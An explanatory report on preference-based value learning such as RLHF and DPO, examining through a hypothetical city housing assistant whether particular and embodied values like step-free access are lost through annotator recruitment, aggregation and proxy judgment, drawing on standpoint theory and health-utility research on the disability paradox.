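# Representing particular and embodied human values in preference-based value learning

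## What does it mean to learn values from preferences, and which values might be missed?

Preference-based value learning is a family of methods for teaching an AI system what people want. Developers collect people's choices, rankings or ratings, infer from them what those people value, and train the system on the result. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to produce outputs that a model of human judgment scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a program that continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

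Learning from preferences is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour without knowing how to define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to specify success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In the paper's experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

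Companies still collect this kind of data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. In its system card for GPT-5.5, a public document on the model's design and safety, OpenAI mentions material from users and human trainers, and adds that its reasoning models also learn by reinforcement to think before they answer. Because human preferences are one of several sources of training, a value absent from the ratings might still reach a system another way, such as through the text it first learned from. Critics of the method worry about values held by few people in the data, or by people nobody asked. These values come from living in a certain body, in a certain place, or close to certain other people.

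### From comparisons to a trained system

In a hypothetical example, a city council runs an assistant that advises residents about housing and routes through the city, and trains it on ratings of that advice. Most residents can climb stairs. Some cannot, because they use a wheelchair or a walking frame or have a heart condition, and they need step-free access, meaning a route from door to door without stairs. Residents seldom mention whether they can climb stairs when they type a question.

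Developers start with a language model already tuned on examples of good answers. For each request, the model produces two or more answers, and an annotator, a person whose judgments serve as training data, says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Christiano and colleagues also let annotators mark two clips as equally good, which counted half for each, or as incomparable, which excluded the pair from the data.

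Suppose a resident asks how to get from the railway station to the housing office. Answer A sends the resident over a footbridge with forty steps and takes eight minutes. Answer B uses a ramp under the tracks and takes fourteen minutes.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how the two hang together. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

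$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. If the footbridge scores 2.1 and the ramp 1.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that an annotator prefers the footbridge, or odds of three to one. Scores of 9.1 and 8.0 would give the same result because the gap is still 1.1. Fitting runs the calculation backwards. When 75 annotators out of 100 pick the footbridge, the gap that best explains their choices is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

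That gap is consistent with two different cities. In one, a hundred like-minded annotators would each pick the footbridge three times in four. In the other, 75 annotators always pick the footbridge and 25 never do, because they cannot climb its stairs. The stairs are then a hidden context, a factor that determined the choice but was missing from the reward model's input.

Christiano and colleagues had good reason to focus on inconsistency in individual annotators' answers. Their contractors judged clips against a short task description, so a stray answer was probably a mistake, and their model included a 10% chance that an annotator responds at random. It is much less safe to treat a city resident's unusual answer as a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had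 trained on with 72.4% accuracy. These figures don't separate carelessness from real differences between people. The problem is familiar enough that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator disagreement and ambiguous preferences among the topics of its chapter on RLHF.

In the last step the developers train the assistant to produce answers that score well, while penalising it for drifting from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

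$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The number $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The penalty keeps the assistant among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

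How much the trained assistant's answers vary depends heavily on $\beta$. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model recommended the two routes equally often. With $\beta = 1$ the trained assistant recommends the footbridge three times in four, just as the annotators did. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds rise to nine to one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to about 59,000 to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a smaller $\beta$ clearly favors the majority's route, and the preference of a quarter of the annotators can almost disappear from the advice.

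The score depends on the request as well as the answer. If a resident writes that she uses a wheelchair, and annotators have judged enough similar requests, the reward model can rank the ramp first for her and the footbridge first for her neighbour. Problems arise when the request doesn't mention the wheelchair, or when the data contain hardly any requests that mention one.

RLHF also does well by its own measure, annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

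Two related methods differ from RLHF in where the information comes from or in how developers use it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from what the person does, without asking for comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the system on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls DPO's objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. It does not escape the Bradley-Terry assumption, however: Rafailov and colleagues derive it from that very formula, and the score survives implicitly, as a measure of how much more probable training has made an answer. (Whether DPO always ends up where RLHF would is a separate matter. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match as holding only under conditions.)

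*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that all three methods assume that a reward or utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, models human preferences well. Any doubt about whether such numbers can represent a given value therefore applies to all three, and switching from RLHF to DPO will not remove it.

### Preferences, and the values behind them

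Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone does, and "stated" when the person reports it, for example by rating an answer or choosing between two. A resident who takes the ramp every morning reveals a preference for it, and she states a preference when she picks answer B on the council's rating screen. Inverse reinforcement learning typically uses revealed preferences, while RLHF typically uses stated ones.

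A preference ranks options, while a value is part of the reason for the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking captures only part of what produced it. Someone who clicks on a route with a ramp may care about her knees, about not having to ask strangers for help, or about the mural in the underpass, but the click is the same in each case. Enough choices between different pairs of routes would often distinguish these motives, provided someone thought to include the right pairs.

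Particular values seem more likely to be missed than others. They attach to a specific person, place, practice or relationship rather than to a general type of good, so an equally good substitute will not do. For example, a tenant may want to stay on her street because her sister lives two doors away. If an assistant finds her a cheaper and larger flat across the city, it has overlooked her reason for staying. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists love and friendship among the things whose value markets fail to capture, and both consist largely of attachments of this kind.

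An embodied value comes from living in a particular body, for example with a disability, an illness or a pregnancy. A wheelchair user values step-free routes, and a man with chronic fatigue values a bench every two hundred metres, which a healthy planner might see only as street furniture. For embodied values, substitutes are often acceptable, and any route will do if it suits the person's body.

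Some writers use "embodied values" to mean goals that they ascribe to the body itself, such as keeping blood sugar within a safe range, whether or not the person knows what blood sugar is. This sense is easy to confuse with the one used here, but the two raise different problems. A wheelchair user can tell the council what she wants if it asks, but nobody can ask an organ about its goals. Unless this report mentions bodily goals by name, it uses "embodied value" to mean a value that a person holds because of the body she lives in.

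A situated value is one whose meaning, means of fulfilment or rank among other values depends on its holder's circumstances. The idea comes from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how social position, especially gender, shapes what people know. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) applied it to training language models in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*. They define a situation as the user, the AI system and the surrounding context taken together at one point in time, and they hold that a value can vary with the situation in these three ways.

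People may interpret the same value differently. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of the claim that immigrants are to blame for all our problems, which some people hear as hate speech and others as a political opinion. In the city, residents may all want a safe route home, but one means a route with street lighting and another means one where she doesn't have to wheel over a wet slope.

The way to honour a value also varies, even when everyone agrees on what the value is. According to Arzberger and colleagues, if fairness requires helping the worst-off, a lender should worry most about approving loans that people cannot repay, and a hospital about missing an illness. Of two tenants who both value their independence, one may need a working lift and the other a spare room for a carer.

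People rank values differently. For example, organisations disagree about how much hateful speech to tolerate for the sake of free speech. One person's ranking can also change. A resident who tires quickly may value a short walk over low rent, then reverse that order after a good month of treatment.

Arzberger and colleagues support this scheme with argument and examples, but they ran no experiment to find out how often values vary in these ways. They also allow that a near-infinite number of factors may shape how someone conceives of a value, and no method could record them all. They reply that situations have much in common, and that factors such as age, culture or location often identify groups with shared values. That seems right, and it makes the demand on preference learning more reasonable, since a method would need to register only the differences that change which answer is good.

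The categories overlap. One tenant may want to keep her ground-floor flat because she cannot manage stairs, her sister lives two doors away, and since her operation she has cared more about being near help than about having a garden.

### Where a value can drop out

In the case of the city assistant, values can first be lost when the council recruits annotators. If it hires them through an online labour platform, perhaps none of them has ever had to plan a day around lifts. The council could rely on annotators to imagine what other people need, as developers already do. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to infer what the writer of each request wanted, and acknowledged that the guess might differ from what the writer intended. Nobody should assume how well people who can climb stairs judge on behalf of people who cannot, because that is a factual question.

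If the council uses travel records instead, a resident who never takes the tram because her stop has no lift will look the same as one who dislikes trams. If it asks her directly to choose between two answers that both involve stairs, she will pick the one with fewer stairs, but her choice won't record her reason or that she found both answers useless.

Even when one of the answers includes a ramp, her choice goes into a pool with everyone else's. She is in a minority there, meaning that others outnumber her group in the data, whatever its share of the city. Fitting one score to the whole pool therefore works rather like a vote she can expect to lose. The council could combine the choices by another rule, but other residents might then get advice that suits them less well.

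More ratings would correct random error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but not a systematic omission, where the same group's values are missing every time. If the council knows that some residents need step-free access, it can ask them to rate the assistant's advice and compare their ratings with everyone else's. The tenant with the sister is harder to help, because nothing in the data identifies her and nobody at the council knows there is anything to look for.

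## Whose preferences are collected?

Companies disclose little about the people who rate answers for their current systems. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) also see little transparency about how companies train models on human preferences. The more detailed accounts, from 2020 to 2022, describe small groups of people, and developers may recruit quite differently today.

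### The early annotator pools

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports an optional survey of the people who compared summaries. Respondents varied in age, nationality and education, but were more likely to be White and American. The paper also recommends that, where people might disagree about what a model should do, later work should include members of the groups the model will affect among the annotators.

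Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues recruited the contractors for their assistant, InstructGPT, through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't reply may have differed from those who did. The published table covers gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability.

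Later writers have reported these figures rather loosely. Arzberger and colleagues write that Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up half of all the crowdworkers, but the original figure is 44% of survey respondents. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) claims more broadly that preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people. The InstructGPT contractors were educated and worked in English, but most of the survey respondents were not Western.

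Anthropic's early pool fits that description better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The company invited experienced US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market for small paid tasks, and hired others through Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided which of these prolific workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and judged the quality considerably lower, though from spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

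The Anthropic researchers found that their reward model's scores predicted the crowdworkers' choices well. They concluded that the model would also predict users' preferences, provided the crowdworkers represented those users well. The scores' accuracy therefore does not show that the model would predict the preferences of a user unlike any of the 20 crowdworkers.

### Larger and broader collections

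PRISM, a dataset designed for diversity, covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Its British and American samples match national census figures on chosen traits. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that participants were also asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so the two researchers treat the answers as what was at the top of people's minds. Most of the values that participants named came from fewer than a quarter of them.

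Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from annotators in five countries. It covers far fewer countries than PRISM, but it includes people who could not have taken part in a survey in English.

Ordinary users also supply ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values the method reflects, credits OpenAI with significantly increasing diversity because users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024. The number of countries where people can rate answers is little evidence of who actually rates them. People who find an assistant useless have little reason to keep using it and rate its answers.

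### What researchers report about their raters

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews how alignment researchers treat human values. The reviewers started from four highly cited papers, including the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's paper on its early assistant, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the reviewers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines value, whether it identifies values with preferences or with principles, whose values it concerns, and how many raters took part.

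Of the papers surveyed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 3% gave what anthropologists call a "thick" description, which places a value in the lives of the people who hold it. Most (91%) named no specific group whose values a model should follow. Only 29 papers reported the number of raters, which was usually below 100, though one paper had 13,000.

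These percentages are not equally reliable. Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.47 on preferences versus principles, 0.30 on whether a paper states whose values it means, 0.22 on whether it defines value, and 0.06 on the size of the rater pool, which should be the easiest to look up. Kappa can be low just because nearly all answers fall into one category, so Smart and colleagues also report raw agreement, but this was only 64% for the size of the rater pool. They report overall average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%.

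The figures on rater counts have another problem. Smart and colleagues write that 77% of papers with human raters did not state how many there were. If the 29 papers that did state it were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than the 94 papers the review covers.

The sampling also favours the 82% result, because papers that cite founding works on preference-based training will mostly use preferences. That figure therefore describes one research tradition. The 91% is more informative, because a paper can train on preferences and still say whose they are. Some researchers don't know whose preferences they collected. For *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the researchers collected no demographic data on their annotators and quoted 2018 figures for MTurk as a whole, 75% American and 16% Indian.

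Many papers can also rely on the same pool of annotators. Several papers in the review train or test models on HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected for its early assistant, so the judgments of a fairly small group of American crowdworkers have influenced systems that other people built.

### How people end up outside the data

Researchers who recruit through a platform reach only the people who use it. In a survey of contributors to *Mintaka* (2022), a dataset of questions written by MTurk workers, 61% had at least a bachelor's degree (compared with 32% of the US population), 91% had a job, and 85% lived in cities or suburbs. These workers wrote questions rather than ranking answers, but preference researchers recruit on the same platform. The employment figure would be a concern for the city assistant, because people too ill to work may need its housing advice more than most.

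Access to a model also affects which requests annotators see. Most of the customers who supplied requests for InstructGPT came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge biased the group towards the company's networks. If nobody who needs a ramp writes to the assistant, annotators may never judge a request in which a ramp matters.

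The design of a preference dataset can exclude people by language, and no experiment is needed to show this. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and PRISM recruited only English speakers in all 75 countries. It is much harder to know how the resulting models would have differed if Bangladeshis who speak only Bengali had rated the answers alongside the English-speaking Bangladeshi contractors.

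The papers report what workers earned, but pay figures don't show who turned the work down. Seventeen of the 19 contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' survey thought their pay was fair, but all of them had taken the job. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, gives a rate of $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put them at or above California's minimum wage. A worker who needed an hour for one set, because she typed slowly or listened to each reply through a screen reader, would have earned half as much per hour as one who finished two. Anthropic raised its rates on the assistant project when workers pointed out that one type of model was slow to respond. Piece rates may plausibly drive away people who work slowly, but none of these figures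 measures whether they do.

Screening removes some of the people who have found the work and want it. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of sensitive texts and ranked some answers themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. The cutoff was roughly 75% agreement on both tests. They also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive requests, and asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify offensive speech for. They asked this partly because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

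A candidate whose circumstances lead her to rank answers differently from the researchers is more likely to fail such a test. Some evidence suggests that this screening did little harm. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the test, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's about as strongly as the screened group did. They also agreed with one another more often, by about five percentage points. But the second group came from the same two suppliers, so the comparison doesn't cover people whom those suppliers never reach, and a similar average doesn't rule out that a few candidates with unusual preferences failed the test. Anthropic did not filter by agreement, and its workers matched its researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. It selected for good writing instead, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. That could count against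 someone with dyslexia or limited English who knows exactly which answer would help her.

The rating screen can itself be a barrier for disabled annotators. InstructGPT's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked a list of yes-or-no labels, and then sorted up to nine answers into ranked columns. Ouyang and colleagues show screenshots of this interface but don't discuss whether it works with a screen reader. Someone with limited hand movement might manage one comparison but not hundreds, and someone with an intellectual disability might recognise good housing advice but struggle to keep nine answers in mind. A speech disability would matter where annotators have to talk to a system, which these did not. These barriers are inferred from the design of the task, and finding out how many people such screens exclude would require a study that observed disabled annotators using them.

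Disabled people take part when researchers look for them. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), researchers recruited 170 disabled people to rate ableist comments or to assess AI systems' ratings of those comments. Fifty-five were blind or had low vision, 64 had a mobility impairment, and 95 reported more than one disability. But all of them lived in the US and spoke English at a native level, and the reported categories don't include speech or intellectual disability.

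Figures on disability are seldom available for general-purpose annotator pools, and those that exist are hard to interpret. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model, combines vision, hearing, motor, speech, mental-health, cognitive and learning difficulties in one line of its survey of 116 safety annotators. The figure on that line is 12, which could be a count or a percentage (about 14 people). In *KoSBi* (2023), a Korean dataset on social bias, one crowdworker out of 200 reported a disability and five preferred not to answer. *STAR* (2024), a study of methods for provoking harmful output, reports that 45.7% of participants had no disability, but the rest did not necessarily have one, because some people's details are missing altogether.

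Recording more would carry risks for the annotators. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, uses the judgments of four annotators, and the researchers are withholding the individual annotations to protect the annotators' privacy. In a group that small, a few answers might identify someone.

### When AI models supply the ratings

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges which answer is better, often by written criteria, and training then continues much as in RLHF. Smart and colleagues find papers that justify the switch by calling human raters unreliable, expensive or slow, and some that use no human input even to choose the criteria. They call this trend "alignment without humans".

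The case for AI raters is about accuracy as well as cost. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a language model classify PRISM participants' answers by the values they expressed. On a sample of these answers, kappa was 0.55 between the model and a human coder, slightly higher than the 0.49 between two human coders. However, one of the human coders had seen the model's results before finishing her own. Classifying what someone wrote is also easier than knowing what an absent person would have preferred.

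An AI rater needs no platform account, wage or accessible screen, but its judgments still depend on the people who wrote the text it learned from, rated its earlier answers and drafted its criteria. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, uses a short list of principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that the public generally has no part in writing such lists, and that the lists reduce other perspectives to instructions such as avoiding offence "to a non-western audience". The only more participatory version they could find consulted US citizens alone.

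Written principles have an advantage over anonymous clicks because anyone can read them and propose a change. The city council could instruct its AI rater to prefer step-free routes whenever a resident's request doesn't specify their mobility. This would help wheelchair users even if no annotator had ever used a wheelchair, but it wouldn't help with needs that nobody thought to write down. The council could instead ask the model to answer as a wheelchair user would, though *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) warns that such substitutes can misportray the groups they stand for and flatten the differences within them.

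### Why matching the census is not enough

Recruiting annotators in the same proportions as the population would correct some of the imbalances above, but a pool can match the population on one trait and differ greatly from it on another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 79% of the 324 crowdworkers were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the national share of 32.9%. The KoSBi workers were almost evenly split between men and women, but only one reported a disability.

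Size matters as well as balance. If a share $p$ of the population has some circumstance, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes nobody with it is

$$P(\text{nobody}) = (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of missing a circumstance that affects one person in a hundred, and a sample of 40 has a 67% chance. A sample of 1,500 would include about 15 affected people on average and would almost certainly include at least one. If the circumstance affects one person in a thousand, though, a sample of 1,500 still has a 22% chance of missing it. Real pools are not random samples, and they are more likely to miss a circumstance that makes people less likely to join.

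Arzberger and colleagues distinguish the diversity of annotators' demographics from the diversity of their situations, and argue that a representative pool needs both. Two women of 42 with the same ethnicity, education and income fill the same place in a census sample. One of them may climb the station footbridge without thinking about it, while the other has chronic fatigue and plans her day around benches. Whichever woman the council recruits, its sample will look equally representative.

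The council could set quotas for circumstances directly, for instance by reserving places for residents who need step-free access. It would have to check whether the law allows this, given the limits that Ouyang and colleagues encountered, and ask people about their health. It would also have to repeat these questions, because an annotator might break a hip or become pregnant within months while the pool still matched the census.

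## Can other people judge on behalf of those who live with a condition?

The city council could skip much of this recruiting if residents who can climb stairs judged well for those who cannot. A proxy judgment is a judgment by someone outside a group about what is good for that group. The more accurate proxy judgments are, the less it matters that a group is missing from the data.

### What standpoint theory claims

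Standpoint theory, which took shape in feminist philosophy in the 1970s and 1980s, gives a reason to expect proxies to fail. According to the theory, what people can easily come to know depends on their social position, and people in disadvantaged positions often notice things that better-placed people miss. A wheelchair user has to find out which lifts exist and how often they break down, while a resident who takes the stairs never needs to. The wheelchair user also knows the routes everyone else uses, because the city's maps and signs show them. The philosopher Uma Narayan calls this double knowledge an epistemic advantage, since people with little power know both their own way of life and that of the people who have power over them.

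Sandra Harding, another philosopher, argued that research becomes more objective when it starts from the lives of women and other marginalised people, because researchers then notice assumptions they had unknowingly shared. Donna Haraway added in her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges* that all knowledge comes from someone with a particular body in a particular place, even when scientists present it as a view from nowhere.

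Critics objected that early standpoint theorists wrote as if all women shared one outlook. If all wheelchair users did, the council would need to interview only one of them. Another objection is that the theory implies that belonging to a group guarantees being right, when a wheelchair user can be wrong about which route is shortest or what her blind neighbour needs. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, answered that a defensible standpoint theory includes neither claim. She argued that a social position may help with some questions and not others, and that one has to find out which. This version is much easier to defend but predicts less. The council can't use it to work out how far stair-climbers will misjudge routes, so somebody has to measure that.

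Even when people who live with a condition do speak, organisations may discount what they say. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) reports from 75 interviews with technologists that ethical concerns gained authority when people put them in numbers and lost it when people argued from their own bodies and experience. He found many participants through other participants, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often. Rating screens have an advantage here, because a wheelchair user's rating counts as much as anyone else's and she doesn't have to justify it.

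### Imagining a condition and predicting an answer

An outsider can judge for people with a condition by imagining having it and saying what she would want, or by predicting what they would say. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators did something close to prediction when they guessed what the writer of a request wanted. Most of the health research below asks people to imagine having a condition. Its results apply only loosely to prediction, because a nurse may dread paralysis and still know that many of her paralysed patients enjoy their lives.

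It also matters what kind of mistake the outsider makes. Because only score differences count in the Bradley-Terry model, some mistakes cancel. Suppose that outsiders' scores follow from insiders' scores by $r_{\text{out}} = a + b\,r_{\text{in}}$, with $b$ above zero. Then

$$r_{\text{out}}(A) - r_{\text{out}}(B) = b\,[\,r_{\text{in}}(A) - r_{\text{in}}(B)\,]$$

and $a$ has disappeared. Outsiders could rate every answer far too low and still prefer the same answer as insiders. A $b$ below one only makes their choices less decided: if three quarters of insiders prefer the ramp and $b$ is 0.5, about 63% of outsiders will.

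An annotator's overly bleak view of disability is harmless when it affects both answers equally, but it can seriously distort the comparison when it affects one more than the other. Suppose a resident with failing knees asks whether to risk an operation or move to a building with a lift. An annotator who thinks life in a wheelchair is a disaster will lean too far towards the operation.

### The disability paradox

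The best-known evidence of such gloom comes from studies of quality of life. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) asked why many people with serious disabilities report a good life when most outside observers would think it undesirable. The researchers interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. They attribute this to a balance between body, mind and spirit and to harmonious relationships with other people. Nearly 46% of that group, however, did not call their quality of life good or excellent. And because the interviews were with disabled people, the figure doesn't measure how wrong outsiders are.

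*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a 1994 study by Gerhart and colleagues in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia, a paralysis of all four limbs, rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff expected that their own lives would be average or better with the same injury. The gap is large, but the staff were imagining their own future and were not asked to predict their patients' answers. The list of facts also serves an advocacy purpose, since Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, produced it with Gill's advice.

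People with other conditions give similar reports. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* mentions an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, called their health good or excellent.

The meaning of these ratings is less clear. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the degenerative disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, rejects Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation. On its account, people rating their lives treat the disability as a given and report the good things they still experience, rather than weighing the good against the bad. Constant pain or an inability to communicate lowers the rating because it gets in the way of those good things. If this is right, a resident who rates her life as excellent may still badly want a bench halfway to the shops.

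Others doubt that there is much of a paradox. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, the bioethicist Tom Koch suggested that social support, money, outlook or ways of coping could explain the high ratings. The same paper cites studies in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, for some of them over the long term, and in which the decline was steeper for people who became disabled young or old than for those in mid-life. Outsiders who assume that disabled people are happy would therefore still be oversimplifying.

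### How patients and the public value health

Health economists have made many more comparisons of this kind, because they need numbers to decide which treatments to fund. They give each state of health a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. In the time trade-off, people say how many years in perfect health they would accept in place of a longer time in the state. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten with arthritis gives arthritis a utility of 8/10, or 0.8. In the standard gamble, people choose between the state for certain and a gamble that brings perfect health with probability $p$ and death otherwise. The utility is the $p$ at which they find the two options equally good. On a visual analogue scale, people rate the state by marking a point on a line.

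Agencies disagree about whom to ask. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that the British and Dutch agencies favour the public's values, while a Swedish agency favours patients' values. The public pays for most health care, but patients know what their condition is like. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, found 82 articles with arguments about the choice and sorted the arguments into 16 themes for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's.

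The size of the disagreement depends heavily on what people value. *Mind the Gap* (Peeters, 2011) reprints a 2010 meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout that pools 40 comparisons from 30 studies. Overall, patients gave values 0.20 standard deviations higher than other people did, which is a small difference. The gap was 0.05 on the time trade-off, 0.04 on the visual analogue scale, and close to zero on the standard gamble. Over twenty years, a gap of 0.05 still adds up to a year of perfect health.

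When patients and other people both valued a written description of a condition, their valuations differed by only 0.14 standard deviations. When patients valued their own health and the others valued a description, the difference was 0.67, though this figure comes from only six comparisons. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* also distinguishes between whose values researchers ask for and which state those people value. In a study Peeters cites, people undergoing radiation therapy valued their actual experience more highly than a description of it.

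So the gap between the judgments of people who live with a condition and those of people who don't seems to come less from differences between the two groups than from the difference between living with the condition and reading a short description of it. This is a problem for preference learning because annotators nearly always judge from a few lines of text, and recruiting patients to read the same lines may not recover everything the description leaves out.

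*A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, by Dolders and colleagues, found no significant gap across 78 estimates from 33 articles. Peeters and Stiggelbout suspect that it counted several estimates from the same people as if they were independent. The direction of the gap can also reverse. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites a review in which patients gave lower values than the public when researchers used the time trade-off.

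In Peeters and Stiggelbout's meta-analysis, ratings by professionals and other proxies differed from patients' ratings by about zero on average across 12 comparisons, against 0.27 for the general public. But the contrast between professionals and the public was statistically significant only on the visual analogue scale. The 12 comparisons also varied widely, so some professionals may have rated conditions too high and others too low, with the errors canceling out in the average. Most importantly, the meta-analysis left out every study in which outsiders answered as they thought the patient would, so it can't show how well people predict patients' answers, which is the skill an annotator needs.

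### Why outsiders' valuations differ

Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson examined the disagreement in a 2003 commentary, *Whose quality of life?*, and researchers still argue over its causes. One explanation is that outsiders focus on losses. A sighted person who imagines being blind thinks of driving, films and faces, and forgets that dinner with friends would go on much as before. Descriptions of a condition make this worse because they mostly list limitations. Psychologists have found this "focusing illusion" in young academics who imagined being refused a permanent post and in football fans who predicted their mood. But Peeters notes that a study of people imagining a disability found no evidence of it, so the explanation has the least support for the kind of judgment discussed here.

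Outsiders may also fail to foresee adaptation. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, write that patients can reach high levels of well-being because they eventually learn to adapt. An outsider may be picturing the first week with a condition when the patient is describing the tenth year. In experiments that Peeters cites, researchers made members of the public aware of their own ability to adapt. Their valuations rose on the visual analogue scale and on a method that trades off numbers of patients, but not on the time trade-off or the standard gamble. (Whether preferences that people have adapted to fit few options deserve less weight is a separate question.)

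The third explanation is that people interpret the rating scale differently. Peeters gives the example of a woman with arthritis who rates her joint pain 8 out of 10, but rates the same pain 5 after having kidney stones, because her idea of a 10 has changed. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, also attribute inconsistent ratings to differences in interpretation. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think that measurement methods are more likely than any cognitive mechanism to account for most of the gap. By contrast, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on people who are conscious but cannot move, argues that people do recalibrate their scales, but that this cannot be the main reason for the gap.

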